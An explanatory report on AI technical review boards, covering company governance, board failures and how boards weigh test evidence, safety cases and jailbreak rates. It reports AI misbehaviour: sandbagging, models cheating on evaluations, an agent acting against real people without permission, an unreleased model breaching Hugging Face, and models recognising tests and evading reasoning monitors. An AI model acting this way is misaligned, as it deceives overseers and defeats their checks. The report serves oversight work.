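# Technical review boards for AI: how they assess risk and how developers take part

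## What is a technical review board, and how can developers take part?

A technical review board is a standing group of experts that examines the evidence on a system's risks and advises or decides on what its builders may do with it. In AI, the system is usually a model, and the board usually considers whether the developer (the company or laboratory that built it) should release it. The board questions the evidence it receives, reaches a collective judgement and passes that judgement to somebody who acts on it. A developer can set up an internal board within its own organisation, and a government, industry body or other party can set up an outside board.

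The term "technical review board" has no settled meaning in AI law, and boards that do this work go by many names, so it is safer to identify them by what they do. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them reported a board that reviewed algorithms, but none of these boards was called an "algorithm review board", the term the researchers used.

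Software engineering has something closer to a formal definition. A standard from IEEE (2008), the engineers' professional association, distinguishes technical reviews from management reviews, inspections, walk-throughs and audits. The standard, which IEEE has since made inactive, sets out how to carry out each type but doesn't specify when a review is necessary or what happens to the results. Those two questions matter little when a team checks its own code, but for AI most of the argument is about them. A board has to settle them in its mandate, the written statement of what it reviews, what it may demand and what its findings can lead to.

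The idea of review boards for AI came largely from medical research, where ethics boards examine studies on human subjects before they start. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposed a similar system for AI, in which an independent body would review a company's impact assessment. In *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment*, Jordan (2021) observed that few of the institutions publishing AI principles both proposed review boards and described how they would operate. Jordan also thought that AI had borrowed the concept without the authority behind it. In the United States, a rule shared by 22 federal agencies governs the medical boards, but AI boards had no comparable rule.

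Boards have since gained some power, mostly from companies rather than legislators. Of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues heard about, five could make decisions and three could only advise. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

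### How a board differs from its neighbours

Several other bodies look at the same models and ask different things about them.

| Body | What it does | A question it might ask about a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Runs tests and measures the results | How many of these laboratory questions can the model answer? |
| Auditor | Checks a company's claims and practices against evidence and a standard | Did the company run the tests it reported, on the version it sells? |
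| Technical review board | Weighs the evidence and judges the risk | Do these results justify a release, and on what conditions? |
| Regulator | Makes binding rules and enforces them | Which companies must pass a review, and what is the penalty for skipping it? |
| Ethics committee | Weighs values | Should anyone build this, and who would bear the harm? |

This section takes its distinction between evaluators and auditors from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It defines evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit can involve both. A review board can do its job without running tests itself, provided that somebody trustworthy has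 run them.

Existing boards mix these roles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a recurring review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes the framework of NVIDIA, a chip maker that also builds models. The framework requires an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, to approve models in the highest risk tier. That committee does a technical reviewer's job despite its title. The typical board described in *Internal Review Boards*, a short guide from the Alan Turing Institute, includes ethicists, lawyers and community representatives as well as technical staff, and it considers bias and privacy along with safety.

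At the other extreme, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a body that would do almost nothing except judge. It would read answers about who controls frontier AI and publish which of them hold up. A good answer would include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or independently tested. An honest admission that no such stop or test has happened would also count. The term sheet describes the body as "Not a regulator, not an evaluator of models, not a standards body."

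### One model through a review

Halyard, an invented company, has finished training a model called Petrel and wants to sell access to it. An outside board reviews Petrel in five steps.

The review starts when Halyard submits a description of the model and its training, the results of its own tests, an account of the safeguards, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In one of Halyard's tests, Petrel correctly answered 30 of 100 hard questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Halyard considers this score low and argues that the model lacks the knowledge to be much help to a criminal.

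A board member then asks what happened with the other 70 questions. Petrel got 10 wrong and refused to answer 60. Of the 40 it attempted, it got three quarters right, so its low score is due more to refusals than to a lack of knowledge, and refusals protect nobody once a user finds a way around them. The board asks Halyard to repeat the test on a version of Petrel with minimal safeguards, and that version scores 72. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues include such versions in their list of what outsiders may need to see. Another member asks whether Petrel might have held back during the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have observed this behavior, called sandbagging, in experiments, so Halyard has to explain how it checked for it.

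The board deliberates without Halyard's staff. One member did paid work for the company last year and withdraws from the case (a recusal). The rest accept the new score but disagree about whether the safeguards are strong enough to make up for it. The outcome then depends on the voting rule. Among the boards in the study by Hadley and colleagues, one decided by majority, one required unanimity, two worked by consensus and one left the decision to its co-chairs. A single member with doubts could block Petrel under a unanimity rule but not under majority rule.

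The board allows the release on two conditions. Halyard must keep the model on its own servers, and before release it must fix a weakness that let testers get around Petrel's safeguards with prompts. Halyard reads the draft finding and points out a wrong date, which the board corrects. It also asks for a milder sentence about the safeguards, but the board refuses. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits work the same way, giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence over the conclusions. The finding then goes to whoever can act on it, and Halyard has to comply because this board's mandate is binding. Under a weaker mandate, the finding would only be advice to the chief executive. According to the policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer made the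 deployment decision, then shared it with the board of directors before going ahead.

Follow-up begins after the release. Three months later, Halyard connects Petrel to software that can operate laboratory equipment. The board had assessed a chat-only model, so its finding no longer covers the product on sale, and the review reopens. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state explicitly the conditions under which they are valid and to expire when those conditions no longer hold, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within weeks.

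### The best source is also an interested party

Halyard had the 60 refusals in its logs all along, but the board learned of them only because somebody asked. The developer knows more about its system than the people who must judge it, which is called information asymmetry.

AI developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, including what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the models did in internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges some legitimate reasons for this, such as security and the protection of intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot close the gap by building their own copy, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A board also cannot ask about a model it has never heard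 of. Companies use some systems only in-house, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to find out which of these exist or what they can do.

So a board needs the developer, but the developer has a stake in the answer. Each extra week of testing gives less cautious competitors time in which they can take customers. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, in which a company races for capability and market position while deciding whether its own product is too risky to sell. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. This conflict can matter even when nobody lies, as with Halyard's score of 30 out of 100, which was true.

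Regulatory capture occurs when a developer's interests sway the overseer's decisions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defined it broadly as the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention. The same work describes how this can happen in AI when policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from companies with a stake in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. Dal Bó's definition is so broad that it would include a company that influenced a decision through good evidence and a fair hearing. A decision that suits the developer does not by itself prove capture. That requires showing that the board would have decided differently if a neutral source had given it the same facts, which is hard to do.

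Some researchers have looked for a narrower version, information capture, in which companies gain their advantage by flooding an agency with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

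That finding is mildly reassuring about public comments but much less so about boards, because anyone can answer a company's public comment with a better one, while only Halyard can submit Petrel's test logs. The study also measured only what commenters supplied, so it doesn't show what the agencies came to believe.

### From sending documents to casting a vote

Developer participation means any part a developer takes in a board's work. Developers who participate more tend to have more influence over the process.

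At a minimum, a developer can supply documents. Brundage and colleagues list training records, raw test logs, incident reports and the minutes of board meetings among the useful ones. The developer chooses which documents to supply unless the mandate specifies them. A developer that also answers questions gives up some of that choice, because the board sets the subject and can interview the engineer who ran a test as well as the executive who summarised it.

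With access to the model, the board or an evaluator working for it can check the answers directly. Access may mean sending prompts and reading the replies, or it may extend to the model's internal workings and training data. Outsiders have mostly had the first kind. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that independent evaluators often worked through the ordinary public interface and rarely got early access more than a few weeks before launch.

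Besides giving the board documents, answers and access, a developer can lend it staff to help with its work. An engineer on loan can quickly explain things that an outsider would take much longer to work out, but will probably want to return to their old job afterwards, which could make them less independent. In the two finance companies that Hadley and colleagues describe, the boards consisted of risk officers who consulted data scientists as needed, which lets specialists inform the decision without making it.

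Developers can also gain influence over a board by paying for it. Organisations that assess AI models rely on philanthropy and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues list insurers and a fund run by a regulator among the possible alternatives. But even an assessor who takes no fee needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model, and so has a reason to keep unwelcome findings quiet.

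Developers take part most directly when they hold a seat on the board and vote. One health-sector board in the study by Hadley and colleagues drew a third of its members from the organisation's leadership and decided by majority. If such a board had twelve members, the leaders would hold four of the seven votes needed for a majority. A seat matters less on a board that can only advise, such as a government board in the same study that included industry representatives but had no power to make decisions.

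### Two questions inside one word

Debates about review boards often confuse two questions about "participation". The first is whether developers take part in the board's work. The second is whether the board has the authority to decide if a developer can go ahead, and so take part in the market.

A bill discussed in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* addresses the first question. Its "participation obligations" would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on request. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) addresses the second. Under its proposal, companies would at first only notify the government before a large training run. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval to start, as rocket launch operators already do.

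A developer may open its files to a board that has no power to block a release, and a board with a veto may see only a completed form. The power to block a release gives a board more leverage to demand documents, but it also gives the developer a stronger reason to want a say in the verdict.

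## What do review boards inside AI companies do?

Halyard answered to a board it did not control. In practice, developers mostly review frontier models themselves, through committees and officers within the same company as the engineers. How much an internal board can do depends on who examines the model, who decides whether to release it, and whether anyone can reverse that decision.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

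At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, examines the evidence and recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks since April 2025, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations and can also make decisions without the group's participation.

The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can require reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different action. The experts can only advise, and the directors who can overrule them have less direct access to the evidence. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them.

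In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet laws in California and the European Union. For the models the framework covers, OpenAI commits to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for their opinion but still does not have to.

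In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting the older policy, its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had determined that an unreleased system, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. A review that covered only releases would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because the model involved had not been released.

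At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, while separate reviews cover the many applications that use those models (Google, 2026). Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of its senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most mental tasks.) A year earlier, the company described an AGI Safety Council, led by Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, that recommended safety measures and worked closely with the internal Responsibility and Safety Council, a review group (Google DeepMind, 2025).

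It is harder to tell who could overrule the forum. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows an "appropriate governance function" to exempt some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, from the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities. That phrase could mean a committee, an executive or a department. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the document, welcomes the framework's tighter security standard but calls its new governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

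Anthropic has relied more on individual officers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, the safety officer mentioned earlier, who approved training decisions as well as releases. Employees could report violations of the policy to this officer anonymously. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board of directors instead.

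Besides its board, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post from 2023, quotes the company's original plan, in which five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic would balance the public's interests against those of stockholders and, within four years, elect a majority of the board. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic consulted the Trust about policy changes and sent it safety reports, but the Trust did not approve releases.

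The Trust gained more power in 2026. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy in February, and in April it authorised the Trust to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must also both approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. This extra check is sensible because every company in a race can argue that its competitors already sell something similar.

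All of this depends on a policy that Anthropic can rewrite, and it published eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. In 2024 the company disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic itself judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also set its own new deadline, extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, which may well have been a good reason.

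### What twelve companies have promised in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, compares these arrangements with those of other developers. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, graded the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion had a checklist and a scale from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

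Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The results that bear most directly on review boards varied much more:

| What the framework should provide | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of risk by a committee of the board of directors | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic at 25%, nine at 10% or below |
| An oversight body beyond the board of directors | Anthropic, 75% | Google DeepMind at 10%, ten at 0% |
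| A risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Median of 0% |
| Somebody whose job is to challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Anthropic and Meta at 25%, seven at 10% or below |
| Internal audit of AI risk management | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside testers' reports | None | All twelve at 0% |

The companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for these rules. They have written down who approves a model in far more detail than who may object or what happens after an objection.

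These scores measure written commitments, not conduct. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for assigning final decisions to its board or the risk management committee, but the score doesn't show whether its directors have ever rejected a model. Elon Musk's company xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company with careful staff would also score badly if its written commitments were vague.

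*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges both problems. It also discloses that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third overall. Grading only the frameworks also affects the rankings. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic's scores are based on its May 2025 policy, so they leave out the powers that the Trust gained in 2026.

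### How to design a board

Before most of these frameworks existed, Schuett and colleagues identified five things a company has to decide when it sets up an ethics board: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. Its responsibilities might include reviewing releases, advising directors, checking the company's risk management or receiving reports from whistleblowers. They thought no single design would suit every company.

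The hardest trade-off is in the board's legal structure. An internal board can learn about a problem by talking informally with an engineer, but management can disband it, and its members may suffer for unwelcome advice. An outside board is more independent and can bind the company through a contract, although the company can still break the contract and accept the legal penalty. An outside board also takes longer to learn about problems, and Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to agree to one. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts.

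Procedural details such as voting rules can change a board's decisions. On a ten-member board, a majority of all members means six votes. If the rules count only the members present and seven turn up, four votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that a demanding voting rule can bias a board towards doing nothing. Depending on the board's mandate, a deadlock either blocks a release that needs its approval or allows one that goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it.

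Schuett and colleagues recommend that a board choose its own later members, and that nobody be able to remove members because of what they decide. They also prefer indirect funding to a yearly payment that the company could withhold. They advise boards to get information from several sources, because managers may be too positive and whistleblowers too negative.

They think an ethics board mostly supports or duplicates work that somebody else in the company already does, which can be worthwhile when the stakes are high. But the testing team may test less thoroughly if it assumes that the board will catch any mistakes, and a part-time board may be able to do little more than a sanity check.

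### What practitioners reported

The best account of how review boards work in practice comes mostly from outside the frontier laboratories. Hadley and colleagues contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. They looked for people who did technical work rather than executives or marketing staff, and included at least three from each type of organisation and each sector. They heard about eight review boards, of which four were in health, two in finance, one in government and one in technology.

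The boards in finance, and some in health, reviewed every algorithm. Elsewhere, a board might read only the documentation or wait for a developer to ask for help. Three interviewees said riskier systems received a tougher review. At one finance company, approval could be almost instant for a low-risk model and take between two weeks and a month for a complex one. At a health organisation, approval could take more than a year for a tool that worked with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

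Ten interviewees said that a review process works best when it fits into the organisation's existing institutions. This helps explain why finance did well, since banks had been checking their models for risk long before they worried about AI. Six interviewees mentioned support from leaders, including one who said, in Hadley and colleagues' paraphrase, that employees care if their boss cares. Three of the six considered this support the most important factor.

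Money was the most common obstacle, raised by 13 of the 17. Reviews slow down development, and three people said their organisation put rapid deployment ahead of ethics. Six said responsibility was hard to enforce, especially where the board could not block anything. On volunteer boards, members put their main jobs first, so reviews came in late.

Almost none of the interviewees could say whether their board worked. Some counted reviews or approvals, but none could name a number that would count as success. One suggested that not being sued might be a sign. Success is hard to measure because an accident that a board prevents leaves no evidence. This also puts the board's staff at risk when a company looks for savings, because the cost of reviews is easier to see than what they prevented.

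This small study relies on the accounts of people who were willing to talk about responsible AI, so it cannot show how common such boards are or whether they reduce harm. It does suggest that a bank's board can fit AI into an existing practice of checking models, while a frontier laboratory has to develop that practice and its board at the same time.

### Three boards that did not hold

In 2019, Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Two of the appointments immediately caused a dispute, and Google employees petitioned for those members' removal. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly in protest at the way Google had set up the council. Google shut the council down one week after announcing it, so there is little evidence of how it would have judged an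 AI system. Schuett and colleagues take the episode as a warning about first appointments, which they suggest leaving to a formation committee with enough time and expertise.

Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board that lasted much longer. Its 11 members met officially twice a year, and Axon paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended. In June 2022, after three years of work, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Nine members resigned, including Miles Brundage, who later led the work on frontier AI auditing described in the previous section.

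Axon's board had experts, money and a record of published reports, but it could not make the company wait. The strongest thing its members could do was resign, and they could do that only once. Later that year Axon set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. The old board would have had more leverage if it had had the right to see every product before it was announced, although Axon could still have ignored its advice.

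Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine, without the board's approval. The account came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had.

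This board formally had the power that Axon's lacked. But a board can only refuse models that are brought to it, and engineers at one company could apparently release a model to users without taking it to the board. A stronger mandate would not have helped much by itself. The companies also needed a release process that could not proceed without a recorded approval, and a definition of "release" that included small trials. Some of the boards in Hadley's study had taken a step towards this by timing their meetings to fit the release process.

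### Could any company pass a simple test?

These failures show why an organisation chart is weak evidence that anybody can stop a model. To get better evidence, *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, proposes that companies state publicly who inside the organisation can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Every answer would need a named person, a date, a number, and either proof that a stop has been used or tested or an admission that none has.

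Suppose Halyard replies that it has "robust processes for responsible release". That reply would fail on all four counts. One that would pass is that Ana Ruiz, its head of safety, has had the power since 1 March to halt any launch but has never used or tested it, and that her team challenged 12 decisions this year and changed four. The four changed decisions are the most informative part, because a good reviewer may improve a launch long before anyone has to cancel it.

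The demand for a named person conflicts with what some practitioners believe. Hadley's interviewees worried that a single decision-maker could have too much work, too little breadth or a conflict of interest, and they saw a committee as a remedy. *Who Can Say No?* focuses more on the risk that responsibility disappears inside committees. The two views are compatible if a committee examines the evidence and one person signs the decision, with a record of who disagreed. The signer would then have to explain why they overrode a warning.

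The arrangements described above allow a rough grading of companies, though *Who Can Say No?* does not grade any itself. OpenAI does best on the power to stop a system, because it paused a major training run in August 2026. Its framework is weaker on identifying the person responsible, since it assigns decisions to "OpenAI Leadership". Timing is also a concern, because the power to stop a system does little good until the person who holds it knows there is a problem. In May, engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic behind the Hugging Face breach, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

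Anthropic does well on dates because it publishes a log of its policy changes, and an individual officer comes closer to a named person than a leadership team does. But on stops, the log contains only an April 2026 clarification that Anthropic remains free to pause development, which would not count under the test as proof that anyone has used that power. Google DeepMind has a forum that approves releases, but under the test a committee cannot be the owner of a decision. NVIDIA has committed to regular safety drills, which could count if they included shutting down a system in front of an independent observer.

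None of these documents would clearly pass, mainly because they omit the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. Any of the companies could fix this within weeks by publishing the missing facts. That ease is both the test's attraction and its main weakness, because a company could pass by honestly describing a feeble system. Three of the proposal's four authors also have a stake in it, as they disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

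The part of the test about outsiders is the hardest to pass. *Who Can Say No?* found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Anthropic could cite its Trust, which must approve decisions that rest partly on marginal risk. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the company created their role, so it is debatable whether they count as outsiders.

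## How does a board judge the risk of an AI system?

A board that can stop a release usually decides whether to do so using a file compiled by the developer. The file contains tests of what the model can do, attempts to break its safeguards, records of past incidents and a safety case. No number in the file measures the risk directly, so the board has to estimate it by judging how much each piece of evidence can support.

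### What is in the file

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but their results depend heavily on the test chosen. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but solved none in the top "Elite" tier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the same model on a well-secured simulated company network, which the model broke into on every attempt that ran to completion. A board that saw only one of these results would have a poor idea of the model's abilities.

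Test scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. A score may be too low because the testers stopped too early, since AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on a model's computing power changes its measured ability. It may also be too high because the model cheated, which AISI reported seeing in all of its cyber evaluations. A board should therefore ask how much computing power the testers allowed and whether anyone read the transcripts.

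Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent. Testers write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the safeguards, and count how many work. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's testing, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor. However, an attacker can keep trying after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once.

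Incident records can reveal problems that no tester thought to look for. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's permission. AISI disclosed this and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers that the target trusts. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. However, incident records rarely include how much a system was used. Three incidents in a month could also mean either that the model is dangerous or that its developer is unusually good at noticing incidents.

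A board has a lot to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers jailbreaks, hacking, the model's honesty with users, and outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. A safety case connects such material to a decision.

### Taking a claim apart

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how safety cases could work for these systems. A safety case starts with a claim about an outcome, such as that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. An argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and evidence supports each of them. The case also defines its scope, which is the set of conditions under which it holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

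OpenAI applied a similar burden of proof to Astra before its release. A model reaches the company's critical cybersecurity threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, it strengthened its security controls while testing continued.

Halyard's original case for Petrel, that the model knew too little to be dangerous, is what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. They expected early safety cases to rely on it, but the retest with minimal safeguards ruled it out for Petrel. Halyard now claims instead that its safeguards prevent malicious users from getting useful help with dangerous viruses. It offers three smaller claims in support:

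| Smaller claim | Halyard's evidence | A reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks dangerous requests | Testers attacked the repaired filter 300 times and failed every time | Did they have the skill and patience of a real attacker? |
| Halyard bans people who keep trying | It banned 40 accounts last month | How many accounts did it miss? |
| Nobody can steal the model and remove its safeguards | A security firm inspected the servers in March | Has Halyard changed the servers since? |

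A careful reviewer looks at the argument before the evidence. The three smaller claims could all be true without proving the main one, because another company could build Petrel into its own product, and Halyard cannot ban that company's users when it doesn't know who they are. Halyard can fix this by adding a fourth claim about business customers or by narrowing the scope to people who use Petrel directly, but not by running more tests of the filter.

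The reviewer then examines the evidence. Buhl and colleagues suggest reproducing selected tests, so the reviewer might repeat 30 of the 300 attacks and add a few that the testers didn't try.

It is easy to leave gaps like the one about business customers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that methods for anticipating misuse were still immature and that most organisations did not systematically list misuse scenarios. Such a list is hard to complete because what a model can do depends on prompts, tools and the products around it.

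Ziosi and colleagues find unsettled problems at every stage of risk management and sort them into three kinds. Some lack a scientific consensus, some arise because developers' practices clash with established risk management, and some persist because organisations fail to do what experts already agree on. A strict board can address poor implementation, but it cannot require Halyard to use a method that does not yet exist. Ziosi and colleagues also caution that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers understand too poorly to criticise.

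Buhl and colleagues thought a review body would ideally have expertise in frontier AI and risk assessment, time to examine a case in depth, the power to gather information, and access to the model. It would also need secure storage for trade secrets and some check on its work, such as appeals or audits. Reviewers who read only the developer's argument may look for reasons to agree with it, so a third party could write an opposing "risk case". A new body might start by giving advice and gain the power to make decisions once it has had some practice.

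It is less clear whether safety cases improve safety. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them, and practitioners mostly consider them effective, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they are. Critics say that safety cases create false assurance because a good one is hard to write and hard to review. This criticism is a better reason to distrust a finished safety case than to stop asking for one. The reviewer could spot the missing business customers only because Halyard had written its argument down.

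### What 300 clean tests prove

Halyard's most impressive evidence is the 300 failed attacks. They don't prove that the filter never fails, because a filter with a small weakness could also withstand 300 attacks by luck.

Suppose that every attack has the same probability p of succeeding and that the attacks are independent. One attack fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, find the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

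(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A filter that let through 1% of attacks would block all 300 about one time in 20.

The true rate may be far lower than 1%, but these tests alone cannot show that. If people made a million dangerous requests, a 1% rate would let through 10,000 of them. To support a limit of one in 100,000, Halyard would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

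Direct testing is not a practical way to measure the risk of a catastrophe. One of Buhl and colleagues' illustrations defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without such an event to support a claim that its system was below this limit. A developer that claims to meet such a limit must therefore have combined estimates for several steps, each with its own uncertainty, and a board should ask to see those estimates.

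The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent and resemble real ones. If the testers wrote 30 prompts, ran each ten times and nearly always got the same result from the repeats, Halyard has closer to 30 trials and a bound of 10%. If Halyard used the same prompts to repair the filter and then to test it, a clean result mostly shows that it fixed the weaknesses it already knew about. If all the testers wrote in English, their results don't show what an attacker could achieve in another language.

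### When the model can tell it is a test

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated. Passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) also describe tests in which the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though they don't prove that the model was pretending.

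A test environment can reveal to an AI system who is testing it. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what software can reach. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

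If Petrel recognised four out of five tests and always refused dangerous requests in those, only 60 of the 300 clean results would be evidence of how it treats real users, and the bound would rise from 1% to 5%. If Petrel recognised every test, there would be no bound, and Halyard would learn nothing more from another 3,000 tests of the same kind. The board would need tests that look like ordinary work, evidence from the model's internal workings, or data from actual use. OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-6 Astra, forecasting misbehaviour by simulating internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

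When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than the abilities it demonstrates, because good behaviour is easier to fake. A model can also hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one, so a successful break-in is firmer evidence than a failed one, provided that the model didn't cheat.

### Five reviewers and one limit

Even with good evidence, reviewers can disagree about the risk. Petrel's board has agreed to approve the model only if the chance of serious misuse in its first year is no more than 5%. Its five reviewers put that chance at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 20%.

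| Rule | Result | Does Petrel pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 2% | Yes |
| Mean (the total divided by five) | 6% | No |
| Majority vote on whether the risk is within the limit | Four to one | Yes |
| Unanimous vote on the same question | One objection | No |

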